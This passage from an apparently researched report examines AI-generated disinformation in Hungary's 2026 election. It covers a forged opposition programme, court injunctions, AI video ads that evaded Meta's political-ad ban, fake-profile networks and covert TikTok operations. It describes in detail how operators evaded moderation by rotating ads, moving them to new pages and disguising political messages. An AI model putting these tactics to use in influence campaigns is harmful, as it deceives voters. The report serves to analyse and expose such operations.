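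Panyi's sources said officials had planned the raid to provoke a confrontation with Ukraine that Orbán could use in the campaign. If so, the genuine official pictures probably did more to mislead voters than Ripost's fakes. The official pictures showed real money and prisoners and came from the state, so they made an unsupported accusation look like the result of an investigation.

The tax authority later also published a video from a courier's phone. According to Euromaidan Press' *Hungary robbed $82 million from Ukraine’s state bank* (2026), the couriers had recorded it a year earlier as a joke about preparing documents in a public toilet, and the Hungarian subtitles added a phrase about "corruption money" that nobody had spoken. Euromaidan Press is a Ukrainian outlet and hardly neutral in this dispute, but anyone who understands the couriers' language can check the subtitles against the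 sound. If its account is right, a government agency published a cheapfake, and people who distrust tabloids may well believe it because it came from the tax office.

A few weeks before the raid, AI-generated images appeared online that, like Ripost's, imitated news photographs. They showed a Hungarian memorial in Transcarpathia, the region where most of Ukraine's ethnic Hungarians live, covered with anti-Hungarian slogans, Ukrainian nationalist symbols and a swastika. Vandals had damaged the real monument several times, which made the images easier to believe. Kyiv Post reported that some users demanded retaliation.

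In 2025, pro-Fidesz content creators also used AI to alter a picture so that Magyar seemed to hold a Ukrainian flag. On 15 March 2026, a group unfurled a real Ukrainian flag at his march in Budapest, and government politicians quickly shared the photographs. Within a day, people had identified the flag-holders as linked to Fidesz's youth wing. The photographs were authentic, so no AI detector would have flagged them.

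### The forged Tisza programme

The story about Tisza's secret taxes began with a shorter document. In the summer of 2025, Index, a large pro-government news site, reported on a memorandum dated 17 July that proposed a higher income tax. The memo supposedly came from Tisza's "economic cabinet", a body that did not exist. According to XpatLoop's *Index Lied* (2025), Magyar announced in late November that a court had found the memo was not Tisza's. He said that Magyar Nemzet, a pro-government daily, and Ripost had to correct their reports.

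Index published the 600-page document at almost the same time. Szelényi dates it to September 2025, but the news reports place it in late November. It therefore can't have been the source of the October videos about taxes and pensions, which came after the memo.

Magyar Nemzet's *Brutal HUF 1300bn Austerity Plan* (2025) presented the 600-page document as Tisza's full economic programme and said that several signatures authenticated its chapters. It said beer would cost 50 to 60 per cent more, while wine and cigarettes could double in price. Income from rent, property sales and investments would be taxed at 20, 30 and 40 per cent. *‘Fabricating proof’* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that the document also included a tax on cats and dogs.

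Some of these proposals were absurd, but others, such as higher taxes on investment income, resemble policies that real parties support. The length probably also made the forgery more convincing, because few voters would read 600 pages and a document of that size looks like the work of a large team. A language model can produce that much text much faster than a person can.

The evidence that someone used AI is good but incomplete. Daily News Hungary reported that, by Magyar's account, the first court judgment said some references in Index's article were AI "hallucinations", or sources invented by a model. EDMO called the programme "AI-written", and Mérték (2026) described it as AI-generated. Invented references are a typical fault of language models, but they do not show how much of the text a model wrote.

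It is less clear who created the document. Konrad Bleyer-Simon, a disinformation researcher and co-author of Political Capital's study, told Desmarais that Orbán's party had created it and leaked it to Index. The reported court findings establish that the document had no connection to Tisza, but not who forged it.

Orbán treated the forged programme as genuine. About a week after Index's article, he wrote on Facebook that the one good thing about the package was that "it only exists on paper". The post also appeared on his official website, miniszterelnok.hu, under the title *Tisza’s austerity package released*. Magyar Nemzet's *PM Orban Finds One Good Thing About the Tisza Party’s Austerity Package* (2025) quotes his claim that Tisza would take 1,300 billion forints from families and 3,700 billion from businesses. Fidesz then used the invented policies on posters around the country, according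 to Desmarais. A voter could now see the same claim in a news report, on the prime minister's website and on a poster, and reasonably mistake this for three separate confirmations.

Tisza denied the story immediately but had not yet published a full programme. In early January Magyar was still promising to present the "real government program" that month, according to Telex's *Péter Magyar* (2026). Voters who wanted to check the forgery could therefore compare it only with scattered party documents and Tisza's denial.

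### The household tabloid and the courts

In December the tabloid Bors prepared a free special edition about Tisza's alleged tax and austerity plans. Its publisher, Mediaworks, planned to deliver it to more than four million households, enough to reach almost every voter, including people who never saw a Fidesz video.

The Budapest Metropolitan Court banned the edition, in print and online, before deliveries were complete. According to Daily News Hungary's *Hungarian tabloid defies court ruling over Tisza Party misinformation*, the court reasoned that the taxes described in Bors differed so much from Tisza's official documents that the publisher should have known they were misleading, and that press freedom could not justify the harm of distributing them so widely. The ban was a temporary injunction that applied immediately, even if the publisher appealed.

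Bors continued anyway, arguing that the court had decided within half a day without properly examining the content, and that the distribution company had received no formal ban. The first complaint deserves some sympathy because stopping a newspaper before a full hearing is a serious step, but a full hearing would have come after the papers had been delivered. Bors knew about the ruling, so its second argument was a way around it.

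Pro-government figures also attacked the judge, suggesting that someone with the same name and address appeared in the leaked data from Tisza's app. They presented no evidence that the judge was connected to the party. In Magyar Nemzet's *Think Tank Chief* (2025), Miklós Szánthó, head of the pro-government Center for Fundamental Rights, argued that judicial independence ends where political activism begins. At an anti-government protest in Budapest in early January, the independent MP Ákos Hadházy called the distribution "a simple case of election fraud", according to XpatLoop's *Opposition to Bring Hungary to Standstill if Fidesz Wins Election Via Fraud* (2026).

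EDMO wrote after the election that the paper went to every household "despite a court ruling". That ruling was the December injunction against Bors. The judgments against Index came later, in separate cases:

| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Budapest Metropolitan Court | Index need not correct its article on the tax memo, because the article expressed an opinion |
| December 2025 | Budapest Court of Appeal | Overturns that decision and orders a new hearing |
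| December 2025 | Budapest Metropolitan Court | Temporarily bans the Bors special edition |
| First half of January 2026 | Budapest Metropolitan Court | Orders Index to correct its article on the memo and, in a separate case, its article on the 600 pages |

Index appealed against the January judgment on the 600-page document and lost. It had to publish a correction within five days of the final ruling and pay 500,000 forints (about €1,370) in legal costs. The court had noted that the document lacked official markings and referred incorrectly to Tisza's internal structure, Daily News Hungary reported.

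A court could act against Index because it was a named publisher, unlike the anonymous Facebook pages that spread war videos. But Index's correction appeared only after the election, when Magyar was preparing to take office. In it, Index acknowledged that the material had no connection to Tisza and that all claims based on it were unfounded. Magyar complained that Index had put the correction in small print at the bottom of the page, after running the original story prominently on its front page for days.

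## How did the videos reach voters after political advertising was banned?

Until the autumn of 2025, Fidesz could pay Google and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to show its videos to almost any Hungarian who used their services. Both companies stopped selling political advertising in the EU about six months before the election. Fidesz and its allies built up supporter groups and posted far more videos to make up for the loss. They also kept buying ads, which seem to have helped the AI videos reach voters more than anything else did.

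### Why Google and Meta withdrew

Google and Meta chose to stop carrying political ads in the EU rather than apply detailed new EU rules on the ads' transparency and targeting. The regulation, in full force from 10 October 2025, did not ban political advertising. Google announced its decision in November 2024 and stopped on 22 September 2025. Meta announced its decision in July 2025 and stopped on 6 October, citing "legal uncertainties", according to Euronews (2026). TikTok had banned political ads worldwide in 2019.

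Google and Meta still had to decide which ads were political, because non-political advertising was still allowed. Meta's English-language rule covers any ad by, for or about a candidate. *Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026), a monitoring brief by the Berlin-based civil liberties group Liberties, pointed out that the Hungarian version can be read more narrowly, as covering a candidate's ad only if it tries to influence an election. Under the English rule, Meta could have blocked the pages of known politicians. In Hungary it judged ads individually by their content, which is closer to the narrow reading. Liberties accepts that the difference in wording may just be a poor translation.

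### What Fidesz lost

Between 29 December 2024 and 27 September 2025, advertisers spent €10.6 million on political ads on Google and Meta in Hungary. According to Political Capital's *The government dominated social media advertising in Hungary again in 2025*, €9.2 million of this, or 87 per cent, came from the government's side:

| Advertiser | Spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fidesz and its politicians | €3.4 million | 32% |
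| Proxy organisations | €3.1 million | 29% |
| Pro-government media | €1.9 million | 18% |
| Government institutions | €0.8 million | 8% |
| All other parties and politicians | €0.8 million | 8% |

Independent media, civil society groups and unclassified advertisers spent the rest. More than four fifths of the money went to Meta. Denmark was the only EU country where political advertisers spent more per resident on Meta's platforms than they did in Hungary.

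Fidesz also needed advertising more than Tisza did. Political Capital's *Political campaigning on social media in the “post-reality” and post-advertisement era* (2026) found that Tisza candidates had fewer followers than Fidesz politicians but got twice as many reactions. Facebook tends to show posts with more reactions to more people, so Tisza's posts reached a wider audience without payment. After the ban, Fidesz could no longer buy advertising to counter that advantage.

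### The ads that ran anyway

NEM hardly paused its advertising. *The Houdini Ads* (Hunyadi, Krekó and colleagues, 2025) counted 76 ads for eight of its AI videos between 10 October and 4 December. Meta removed 47 of them, ten within an hour of launch and eighteen only after a week or more. For one video, NEM ran 30 ads that differed only in their target audience. Meta classified 21 of these as political but not the other nine.

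By late March, NEM had launched 183 political ads since the ban and spent at least 73 million forints (about €200,000), according to the April instalment of Liberties' monitoring. Meta eventually classified 84 per cent of them as political, often after they had reached large audiences. The source of the money is still unclear. The investigative site VSquare found that the company behind NEM belonged to Bence Apáti, a pro-government media personality, and that its accounts did not show where its revenue came from.

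One NEM video that had no advertising got 28,000 views, while the eight advertised videos each got between 121,000 and 28 million. NEM may have chosen not to advertise the first video because it was weak, but the gap in views is so large that advertising almost certainly explains most of it.

Fidesz politicians advertised from their own pages too. Between 1 January and 11 February 2026, 20 pages affiliated with the party ran 456 ads. Liberties reported that Meta had classified 31 per cent of them as political by 13 February and 71 per cent three days later, so it classified many of them late. Over the same six weeks, Tisza's pages ran no ads and the pages of the opposition Democratic Coalition (DK) ran one.

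### Did AI help the ads get past Meta's filters?

NEM's cartoon is the best example of a political ad that did not look like one. In it, a fox carries out a "property inspection" among animals living on the bank of the river Tisza and tells them how much a coming property tax will cost them. The animals decide that moving there was a bad idea. Hungarians would connect the river with the party of the same name, but a filter that searches for politicians, party names and logos would find very little.

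The government did something similar without a cartoon. Its billboards attacked "Brussels' puppets" and showed von der Leyen's face, while its Facebook ads made almost the same accusation but left her out. Google also accepted the government's ads, and categorized one about "the West's puppets" as "Beauty and Personal Care".

Hunyadi and colleagues concluded that Meta's filters could not reliably handle video, especially AI-generated video. The possible reasons they gave were imperfect algorithms, a lack of interest in dealing with unusual ads, and too little spending on software and human reviewers for a small market with its own language. Most of these problems would affect any Hungarian video, whether or not it was made with AI. AI probably helped the videos get past the filters by making it cheap to tell a political story without showing a politician, and to change the story when Meta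 objected.

This explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. Outsiders cannot inspect Meta's filters, and none of the studies compared AI and filmed versions of the same message. The available figures do not clearly support it either. Three Facebook pages that presented themselves as lifestyle, infotainment or regional news outlets ran 1,257 ads for short videos featuring Bence Tuzson, the justice minister. Meta classified only 4 per cent of them as political, compared with 84 per cent of NEM's ads. The comparison is rough, because the two sets of ads ran over different periods and NEM had already attracted much attention. Still, it suggests that looking harmless helped ads avoid being classified as political at least as much as being made with AI did.

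Some AI-generated ads ran on Meta's platforms even though they were openly political. NEM advertised its video of Péter Magyar in a straitjacket in six versions, and its AI-generated phone call between Magyar and von der Leyen in fifteen. Demény and colleagues found that Meta later classified all fifteen as political, but several had already reached more than 400,000 users each. These videos showed the best-known faces in the campaign, so Meta's failure to block them can't be explained only by advertisers disguising political content.

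### Four anonymous pages in one constituency

The best-documented case comes from Pest County 5, a constituency of five municipalities where Tuzson was defending his seat. *The Enforcement Gap* (Voltsichina, Molnár et al., 2026) traced 662 ads there to four Facebook pages, all created between December 2025 and February 2026. Nobody has identified the people who ran the pages.

Two of the pages, "Not Our War" and "Not Our Path", spread the AI war videos. The other two were false-flag pages, which pretended to support one side in order to help another. "Dog Adventures" promoted the Two-Tailed Dog Party, a small satirical party, in cartoon-style AI videos. One video suggested that Tisza's local candidate might be benefiting from "Fidesz's robbery". "For a Clean Future!" copied the branding of DK, another small party, and used lifelike AI versions of the local DK and Tisza candidates. The Two-Tailed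 Dog Party and DK both denied any connection with the pages.

The candidate with the most votes wins the constituency, so persuading opposition voters to leave Tisza for a smaller party would have helped Tuzson. Voltsichina and colleagues consider this the most plausible purpose of the two false-flag pages. That motive is a good reason to suspect someone on Fidesz's side, but it does not show who paid.

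The page "Dog Adventures" had no ordinary posts. It ran 121 ads for five videos and had at least one ad active at all times for 50 days, until two days before the vote. In 111 of 116 cases (96 per cent), a new ad for the same video started on the day the previous one ended or the day after. The page also ran up to 17 ads for one video at the same time, so that if Meta stopped one, the others continued. Meta's public ad archive does not always show whether the company stopped an ad or the ad reached its planned end, so the 96 per cent figure measures the advertiser's persistence rather than how often Meta's enforcement failed.

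The people behind the war pages adapted to Meta's decisions. In early February, Meta removed five of ten identical ads for a video about a conscripted father because they were too violent, and left the other five running until 23 February. The makers then replaced the opening scene, in which a helicopter is shot down, with one showing the mother's ultrasound. When Meta began removing the video as political instead, editing no longer helped, and they restored the original version.

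The videos could also move to another page. By 28 February, Meta had removed the ten latest "Not Our War" ads for a video about a young couple and their "Mr." and "Mrs." mugs. That day "Not Our Path", a page created the day before, began advertising the same video. The ad ran until 24 March and reached 76,831 accounts.

Meta's enforcement did improve, as the figures for "Not Our War" show:

| Month (2026) | Ads launched | Ads Meta removed | Share removed |
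|---|---|---|---|
| January | 70 | 1 | 1% |
| February | 233 | 175 | 75% |
| March | 76 | 65 | 86% |

But Meta's removal of individual ads added little to the advertiser's costs, and there is no sign in the data that the company acted against the page during these months or linked it to "Not Our Path".

### How many plays per voter?

Pest County 5 has about 76,000 registered voters. In their April study, Demény and colleagues counted 380 ads from "Not Our War" and 93 from "Not Our Path". (The final figures in *The Enforcement Gap* are 379 and 112.) Four of the videos had between 182,000 and 210,000 plays each, which gives:

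- 182,000 ÷ 76,000 ≈ 2.4 plays per voter for the lowest of the four
- 210,000 ÷ 76,000 ≈ 2.8 plays per voter for the highest

Together, the four videos had about ten plays for every voter in the constituency, but this doesn't mean that nearly everyone there saw them several times.

Many of the plays came from people who could not vote in this constituency. Demény and colleagues wrote that the ads targeted only this constituency, but Lakmusz found that 39 of the first 132 "Not Our War" ads had targeted the whole country. By 20 February, the page's ads had reached nearly half a million accounts, adding together the audiences of all its videos. The page had 793,500 plays, or about 1.6 per account for each video. At that rate, even 182,000 plays would mean about 114,000 accounts, far more than the constituency has voters.

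Ads aimed only at the five municipalities also reached people from elsewhere. One "Dog Adventures" ad reached 158,687 accounts, more than twice the constituency's electorate. Meta estimates where users are but does not know where they are registered to vote. The constituency lies just outside Budapest, so commuters and visitors may account for part of the difference.

Ten plays per voter is an average, so most people may have seen the videos a few times, or a minority may have seen them many times. Either way, an anonymous page with 338 followers could buy an audience as large as a constituency for ads that Meta had banned. Tuzson nevertheless lost to Tisza's candidate.

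### More videos and more supporters

Fidesz also tried to reach more people without paying for ads. Facebook's algorithm promotes Reels, the platform's short videos, and in October 2025 the party's social media expert, Magor Dukász, urged its online supporters to make many of them. Fidesz politicians posted more often, while proxy organisations repeated the same messages in harsher language.

AI suits this approach because nobody has to film anything. In the last week of the campaign, Lakmusz's *A very busy week with political ads worth 2 million forints* described a network of about 80 pages, most of them on TikTok, that had published at least 3,000 videos with the government's messages. Facebook took almost no action against the 17 pages on its platform. The number of videos is weak evidence of their success, however. Demény and colleagues found that individual content creators' AI videos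 usually had only moderate reach, and Political Capital saw the extra posting by Fidesz politicians as an attempt to make up for weak engagement.

The party meant its supporter networks to solve that problem. The Warriors' Club, or Fight Club, started in May 2025 as a private Facebook group and grew to about 60,000 members. Politicians and influencers told them which posts to support. Hunyadi and colleagues thought the name might put off less committed supporters. In July, Orbán announced the Digital Civic Circles, which had a milder tone. Some of these closed groups covered a constituency and also organised local activities, while others had a theme and a well-known leader. Orbán said 40,000 people had joined by 28 July, according to Magyar Nemzet's *Support Surges for Digital Civic Circles* (2025).

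Fidesz had created the Circles partly to replace advertising, but it also used ads to recruit members. After the ban, more than 250 ads on Meta's platforms invited people to join, and Meta did not classify these ads as political.

Political Capital's analysis found that both networks increased the reach of posts only to a limited extent and had a modest effect overall. Paid ads had reached far more people, across many pages at once. The size of the groups may partly explain this, since sixty thousand people are less than one per cent of Hungary's electorate. Many of their Facebook friends presumably supported Fidesz already, while an ad could reach hundreds of thousands of people who did not follow the party.

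### The fake profiles

Fake supporters also spread pro-government content. In December 2025, Lakmusz's *Young, attractive, fans of football, Orbán and relationship drama* (2025) exposed nearly a hundred Facebook profiles with AI-generated lives that systematically shared such content. Two of them, "Cintia" and "Zoltán", had announced that they were a couple, and other profiles congratulated them.

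In March, Telex uncovered a larger and cruder network, initially finding about 1,200 fake profiles. It then examined ten Fidesz politicians' posts about the Ukrainian flag at Magyar's march on 15 March and found that 1,954 fake profiles had liked them. Most were recently created pages with an AI-generated picture or none, and they followed almost nobody except Fidesz politicians. Several had names that mean "Bleats", "Grazes" or "Oinks" in Hungarian.

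These profiles gave the ten posts 4,581 likes. According to Telex, the likes were meant to make Facebook's algorithm show the posts to more real users. On most of the posts, these likes made up between a third and a half of all reactions other than the laughing emoji. For the MP Péter Cseresnyés, the share was 67 per cent.

The posts may well have reached more people as a result, but many reacted with laughter. Attila Fülöp, a state secretary, usually got 100 to 120 reactions. His post about the flag got 1,136, of which 643 were laughing emojis and 286 came from fake profiles, so less than a fifth were approving reactions from real profiles. The flag was a big story anyway, so it is hard to tell how much of this the network caused. The posts were not AI videos, so they are only indirect evidence of how fake likes could affect one.

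Telex linked the network to the Digital Democracy Development Agency, which organises the Digital Civic Circles. The network later also ran ads, and the alleged sponsor of some denied any involvement, according to Liberties.

### How much advertising was left?

Political advertising fell sharply after the ban, though many ads got through. Hunyadi and colleagues found in December that most large political advertisers either had no active ads or ran ads that were much less political. Shortly before the vote, EDMO reported that the total volume of political ads on Meta had decreased.

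Ad spending also appears to have fallen after the ban. Before it, the government's side spent about €1 million a month on Google and Meta together. NEM's known spending after the ban was about €35,000 a month. The real total was higher, because other advertisers were active and Meta publishes spending only for ads it has classified as political, and only in ranges. But the total would have had to be almost thirty times NEM's figure to match the earlier level.

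Liberties nevertheless argued that the ban had not reduced online attempts to influence voters and had only moved them to less transparent channels. The move is well supported, but it is difficult to check whether the attempts decreased overall, because nobody has a common measure for ads, fake likes and supporters' comments. If Liberties' claim is about reach, Political Capital's finding that the supporter groups could not replace advertising is evidence against it.

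Nearly all of this evidence concerns Facebook. Google deletes banned ads from its public archive, so researchers have to find them while they are running. When Political Capital reported 15 ads for a government petition, Google neither replied nor removed any of them, although Meta had taken down almost identical ones. Meta removed 73 per cent of the 1,739 items Political Capital reported to it, and 61 per cent of the ads among them. It usually reacted within a day, and within one to two hours on election day.

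On 30 March, less than two weeks before the vote, someone created a Facebook profile under the name "Károly Spingler" with a photograph of a Russian businessman. The profile ran at least 34 ads promoting pro-government influencers and AI videos against Tisza. According to Liberties, the ads cost about €5,000 and reached at least 6.8 million users before Meta removed many of them. That total probably counts people once for each ad they saw, because 6.8 million is more than two thirds of Hungary's population. The price was less than a tenth of a cent for each account an ad reached, so an ad could be worth buying even if Meta removed it within days.

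## What happened on TikTok?

TikTok had banned political advertising long before Google and Meta stopped selling it, so nobody could openly pay to reach voters there as NEM did on Facebook. Instead, anonymous accounts posted AI videos in bulk and relied on TikTok's algorithm, which shows people videos from accounts they don't follow. TikTok had about 3.6 million monthly users in Hungary in the second half of 2025, roughly half as many as Facebook, according to the post-election report by NMHH, the Hungarian media regulator. Many TikTok users are young, and Tisza was strongest among voters under 40, so an attack on Magyar was probably more likely to reach his supporters on TikTok than on Facebook.

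NewsGuard and Lakmusz both investigated these accounts. *Influence Campaign on TikTok Uses AI Videos to Boost Hungary’s Orbán* (Lee and Roache, 2026), published on 20 March 2026 by NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, described 34 accounts that had posted hundreds of AI videos, with about 10 million views in total. Lakmusz had begun monitoring 17 TikTok channels three days earlier, as it reported in *The Matryoshka’s operation has been activated, Péter Magyar got the “truth serum”*. Two days before the vote, Lakmusz reported that the network had at least 63 TikTok accounts and 17 Facebook pages, with at least 3,000 videos between them.

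### Girls, professors and Johnny Depp

Most of the 17 accounts used an invented character to deliver messages that Fidesz was also spreading. The characters included a young girl, an elderly professor, a football fan and the Hungarian military hero Miklós Zrínyi. One account showed Magyar speaking against his own party after an injection of "truth serum".

The 34 accounts NewsGuard identified used teddy bears, vegetables, talking animals, toddlers and Disney characters to insult Magyar and Zelensky. Many of their videos warned that Magyar would let Ukraine conscript Hungarian men, and others predicted higher gas and electricity prices.

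An account called "What if" posted videos of imagined futures under a Tisza government. In one, a rainbow flag hangs next to the Hungarian flag and drag queens teach children in schools. A fact-checker can do little with a video like this, because it shows something that has not happened and doesn't quote anyone. Orbán's caption for the von der Leyen telephone video had also presented its scene as a possible future.

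The account "Hunywood" used AI versions of the actors Johnny Depp and Leonardo DiCaprio and of Jake Paul, an American influencer and boxer. In one video, Depp sits in a luxury restaurant, praises its cheap electricity and warns that this will change if Magyar wins. Lee and Roache found no public record of any of the three men commenting on the election. Hunywood labelled the deepfakes as AI-generated, and few viewers can have believed that Depp was really talking about Hungarian electricity prices. The famous faces probably helped mainly by making people stop scrolling.

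It didn't stop very many of them. Hunywood's 13 videos of the three men had 105,000 views by 17 March, or about 8,000 each.

### The BrüsszelÜzem reports

A more deceptive account, "BrüsszelÜzem" ("Brussels Operation"), posted six fake news reports about Magyar's supposed anger problem. By 16 March they had 385,000 views, about 64,000 each, and 5,400 likes. One of them worked like this:

1. A news anchor announces "extraordinary news", says that Magyar "has shown his true face" and warns that some viewers may find the footage disturbing.
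2. Short clips show Magyar at press events, looking irritated by a technical problem.
3. The anchor speaks by phone to "Dr. Zoltán Ferenczi", a behavioural scientist, who explains that such behaviour is often a sign of suppressed aggression and can lead to physical violence.

The clips of Magyar are real, but the anchor and the scientist are fake. Lee and Roache found no evidence that a behavioural scientist of that name exists. The detection program Hive rated the anchors and guests in all six reports as AI-generated with a confidence score of 100 per cent, though that score does not measure how often the program is right. Visible signs of AI generation included a nearly motionless face and rapid, unnatural blinking.

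The unaltered footage shows Magyar mildly annoyed. The anchor warns viewers to expect something alarming before they see it, and the scientist then predicts violence based on Magyar's irritation. This is close to a cheapfake, except that an AI-generated journalist and expert deliver the false caption.

The reports supported the same story about Magyar's mental state as NEM's straitjacket video, but they looked like evidence. Unlike Hunywood's videos, they had no AI label. A label would have been more useful here than on NEM's enlistment video, because the misleading parts were made with AI. A viewer who knew that the anchor and the scientist were AI-generated would have had little reason left to think Magyar was dangerous.

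### How large was the audience?

The 19 videos from Hunywood and BrüsszelÜzem account for only about 5 per cent of the 10 million views. The rest were of other material, such as the animal videos and the war warnings.

Even if all 10 million views came from Hungary, they would average fewer than three per Hungarian TikTok user. NEM's fox cartoon alone had 28 million plays on Facebook. The comparison somewhat favors Facebook, because NEM paid for advertising and the two companies count views differently, but it suggests that the TikTok accounts were a smaller part of the campaign than one might expect from their number. Lakmusz described the 17 channels it found in March as high-reach, and their videos had reached tens of thousands of people.

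### Signs of a common operator

Anyone can open an anonymous account and attack a politician, so Lee and Roache had to show that the 34 accounts were connected. They relied mainly on creation dates, since 22 of the accounts were created within two days in January 2026. All 34 were anonymous and had either an AI-generated profile picture or a graphic of the Hungarian flag.

Hungary's president called the election on 13 January. That is unlikely to have prompted 22 real supporters to open anonymous AI accounts within two days, though it might have prompted some to start posting. The similar pictures are weaker evidence, because anyone searching for anonymous anti-Magyar AI accounts will find accounts that resemble each other.

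Lakmusz found that the videos were of similar length, that the accounts posted at a similar rate, and that some descriptions used similar wording to warn that the content was AI-generated. The similar length is weak evidence that the accounts were connected, since many video generators produce clips of a fixed length and people on TikTok copy popular formats. The posting rate is somewhat better evidence. The similar wording is the strongest evidence of the three, because people who don't know each other would usually phrase such a warning differently.

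The strongest confirmation came from TikTok, which can compare logins and devices in a way outsiders can't. After NewsGuard sent it a sample of the 34 accounts, the company replied on 18 March that they were part of a covert influence operation, meaning a group of accounts that hide who runs them and act together to sway opinion. TikTok did not publish the data behind its conclusion, and it had received only a sample of the accounts.

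### Did both investigations find the same network?

Nobody has established whether the two sets of accounts overlap, but the creation dates show that at least five of Lakmusz's 17 channels were missing from NewsGuard's list. All 17 started in March, so none of them can be among the 22 accounts that NewsGuard dated to January, and at most 12 could be among its remaining accounts.

The two investigations documented between 63 and 97 different TikTok accounts, because the later set of 63 could include all of NewsGuard's accounts or none. Even if no account appeared in both sets, the same people could have run both, since they could open new accounts whenever TikTok deleted old ones.

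### Who ran the accounts?

Lee and Roache could not trace the campaign's origin, and Lakmusz also found it hard to tell who was behind the pages. But Lakmusz found a link to people close to the government. About half of the pages from its initial search followed a TikTok channel connected to a pro-government celebrity. They also followed a journalist at a pro-government newspaper who had trained at Megafon, the influencer group.

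This link is suggestive, but anyone can follow a public account without its owner's knowledge. Real Fidesz supporters would follow such people, so someone running fake accounts might have them do the same to look real. The pattern is better evidence that the same operator ran the pages than that the celebrity or the journalist was involved. Investigators would need evidence such as payment records, shared login data or a witness to show who was responsible.

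The accounts' messages don't identify the operator either. They matched Fidesz's campaign closely, but so did the messages of many volunteers, paid influencers and Russian outlets.

On 10 March, Magyar wrote on X that Fidesz, with help from Russian intelligence services, would launch a smear campaign "previously tested in Moldova", mainly on TikTok. The comparison had some basis. Before the Moldovan election, NewsGuard had found 50 anonymous TikTok accounts that attacked the pro-European politician Maia Sandu. After the Hungarian vote, EDMO's *Orbán has been defeated, but what comes next?* (2026) noted that the methods of the network Lakmusz had found resembled those of Russian-style operations. But these methods (opening many accounts, filling them with AI videos and replacing the ones that disappear) are easy to copy. The Kremlin and Orbán's government denied Russian interference.

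Botond Feledy, a Hungarian political scientist, suggested to NewsGuard that Fidesz's weak position might have drawn "emergency intervention from Russia" late in the campaign. The timing makes this a poor explanation for the TikTok accounts, because most of those NewsGuard identified were already two months old when it published its report, and TikTok had removed a large pro-Fidesz network the previous November.

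TikTok reported that all four of the pro-Fidesz or anti-Tisza networks it removed between November and March operated from Hungary. A foreign client could still have hired Hungarians to run them, and TikTok did not name anyone. But the company could see more than any of the outside investigators, and an operation run from Hungary is the best-supported explanation so far.

### What TikTok removed

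NewsGuard's article mentioned four covert networks that TikTok had removed in the previous four months for targeting Hungarian politics. Shortly before the vote, the company gave the number as six, according to The Record's *TikTok removes covert networks ahead of Hungary vote as disinformation concerns grow*. The difference is simply the two networks it removed in March. NMHH compiled the details from TikTok's monthly reports:

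| Month of removal | Accounts | Followers | Run from | Political direction and methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 95 | 131,342 | Hungary | For Fidesz; coordinated across several platforms |
| December 2025 | 28 | 18,247 | Hungary | For Fidesz; liked and shared its own posts |
| February 2026 | 107 | 37,070 | Hungary | Against Tisza; posted AI-generated content |
| February 2026 | 45 | 47,114 | Ukraine | Against Orbán and other European politicians; posed as news sites |
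| March 2026 | 91 | 246 | Hungary | Against Tisza; invented personalities and stock photos |
| March 2026 | 62 | 1,452 | Hungary | Against Fidesz; AI-generated profile pictures |

Four of the six networks were on Fidesz's side, and they had 321 of the 428 accounts (75 per cent). TikTok told The Record that "some of the smaller networks" were critical of Fidesz and Orbán. They were smaller by number of accounts, but one of them, run from Ukraine, had the second-largest following of the six. Many of its followers may not have been Hungarian, because it addressed a European audience.

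Follower numbers are only a rough guide to influence. The 91 accounts removed in March averaged fewer than three followers. TikTok may have caught them early, or their operators may have used them mainly to like and share other people's posts, which requires no followers.

The network of 107 accounts is the most obvious match for NewsGuard's 34, because it used AI-generated content to attack Tisza. TikTok told NewsGuard that it had "previously disrupted" the operation behind the 34 accounts, but did not say which removal it meant. If it meant the one in February, that removal missed the accounts from January, which stayed online until NewsGuard asked about them. If it meant the removals in November or December, the operators replaced their lost accounts within weeks.

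Later on, new accounts certainly did often replace deleted ones. Six of the 17 channels that Lakmusz began monitoring on 17 March had disappeared by the time it published its findings a few days later. By 10 April it had counted 63 accounts, and new ones were still appearing. TikTok acted faster and more broadly than Facebook, where the 17 pages stayed up almost undisturbed, but deleting accounts did little to hinder the operators. A new account starts without followers, yet the algorithm can still show its videos to thousands of people, and the operators could make more videos with AI or re-upload old ones.

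The table may leave out many of these replacements. In a statement about Moldova's election, TikTok (2025) separately reported removing more than 40,000 accounts worldwide that year for links to networks it had already disrupted. The monthly figures in NMHH's report also end in March, so they do not cover the last days before the vote, when Lakmusz was still finding new accounts.

TikTok also told The Record that since December it had banned more than 300 accounts for impersonating Hungarian candidates and elected officials, and had removed thousands of videos that broke its election rules. The impersonation had started well before the campaign. *Fake TikTok Accounts are Impersonating Hungarian Opposition MEP's* (2025), by the investigative news site Átlátszó, described a series of fake profiles that attributed false statements to Tisza's members of the European Parliament. Pro-Fidesz media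 cited one of these profiles as real. Tisza suspected Orbán's Fight Club of being behind the profiles, while Átlátszó found signs of a link to a publicly funded pro-government media network based in Pécs, in southern Hungary.

### The comments under Orbán's live broadcasts

TikTok did not accept every complaint. Political Capital sent it a list of 105 accounts that Context, a Romanian research partner, had identified as acting together. TikTok replied that it had found no current violations. According to Voltsichina and colleagues, TikTok seemed to close the cases very quickly. It later examined them further, they write, but never explained what it had checked.

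The analysis they cite for these accounts covered comments rather than AI videos. Context's researchers collected more than 257,000 comments from over 12,500 users under 19 live broadcasts that Orbán held on TikTok between 18 and 29 March. The average of about 20 comments per user, or roughly one per broadcast, would be unremarkable by itself, but the researchers found identical messages repeated hundreds or thousands of times during a single broadcast. In their view, published by EDMO, the aim was to crowd out real discussion rather than persuade anyone.

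Software could produce that pattern, and so could real supporters pasting a slogan on request. Fidesz had tens of thousands of people in online groups that received such requests. If many of the commenters were real, TikTok may have had a reason to leave their accounts alone, but outsiders can't tell without an explanation from the company.

Paid influencers are even harder to detect. TikTok's ban on political advertising also covers creators who take money to support or oppose a politician. Liberties reported attempts to evade this rule by approaching micro-influencers, people with small but loyal audiences. A payment between two people does not appear in an ad archive, and the resulting video looks like any other. Liberties therefore cautioned that the few documented cases on TikTok could mean either that the company enforced its rules well or that outsiders could see very little.

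## Did the opposition use AI too?

Parts of the opposition used AI, but on a far smaller scale than Fidesz. Demény and colleagues found that the only opposition party to make significant use of AI videos was the Democratic Coalition (DK), a small left-wing party that competed with Tisza for anti-Orbán voters. Tisza used very little AI. The videos that supported DK were unusually realistic and more likely to fool people than most of what Fidesz published.

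### Invented voters abroad

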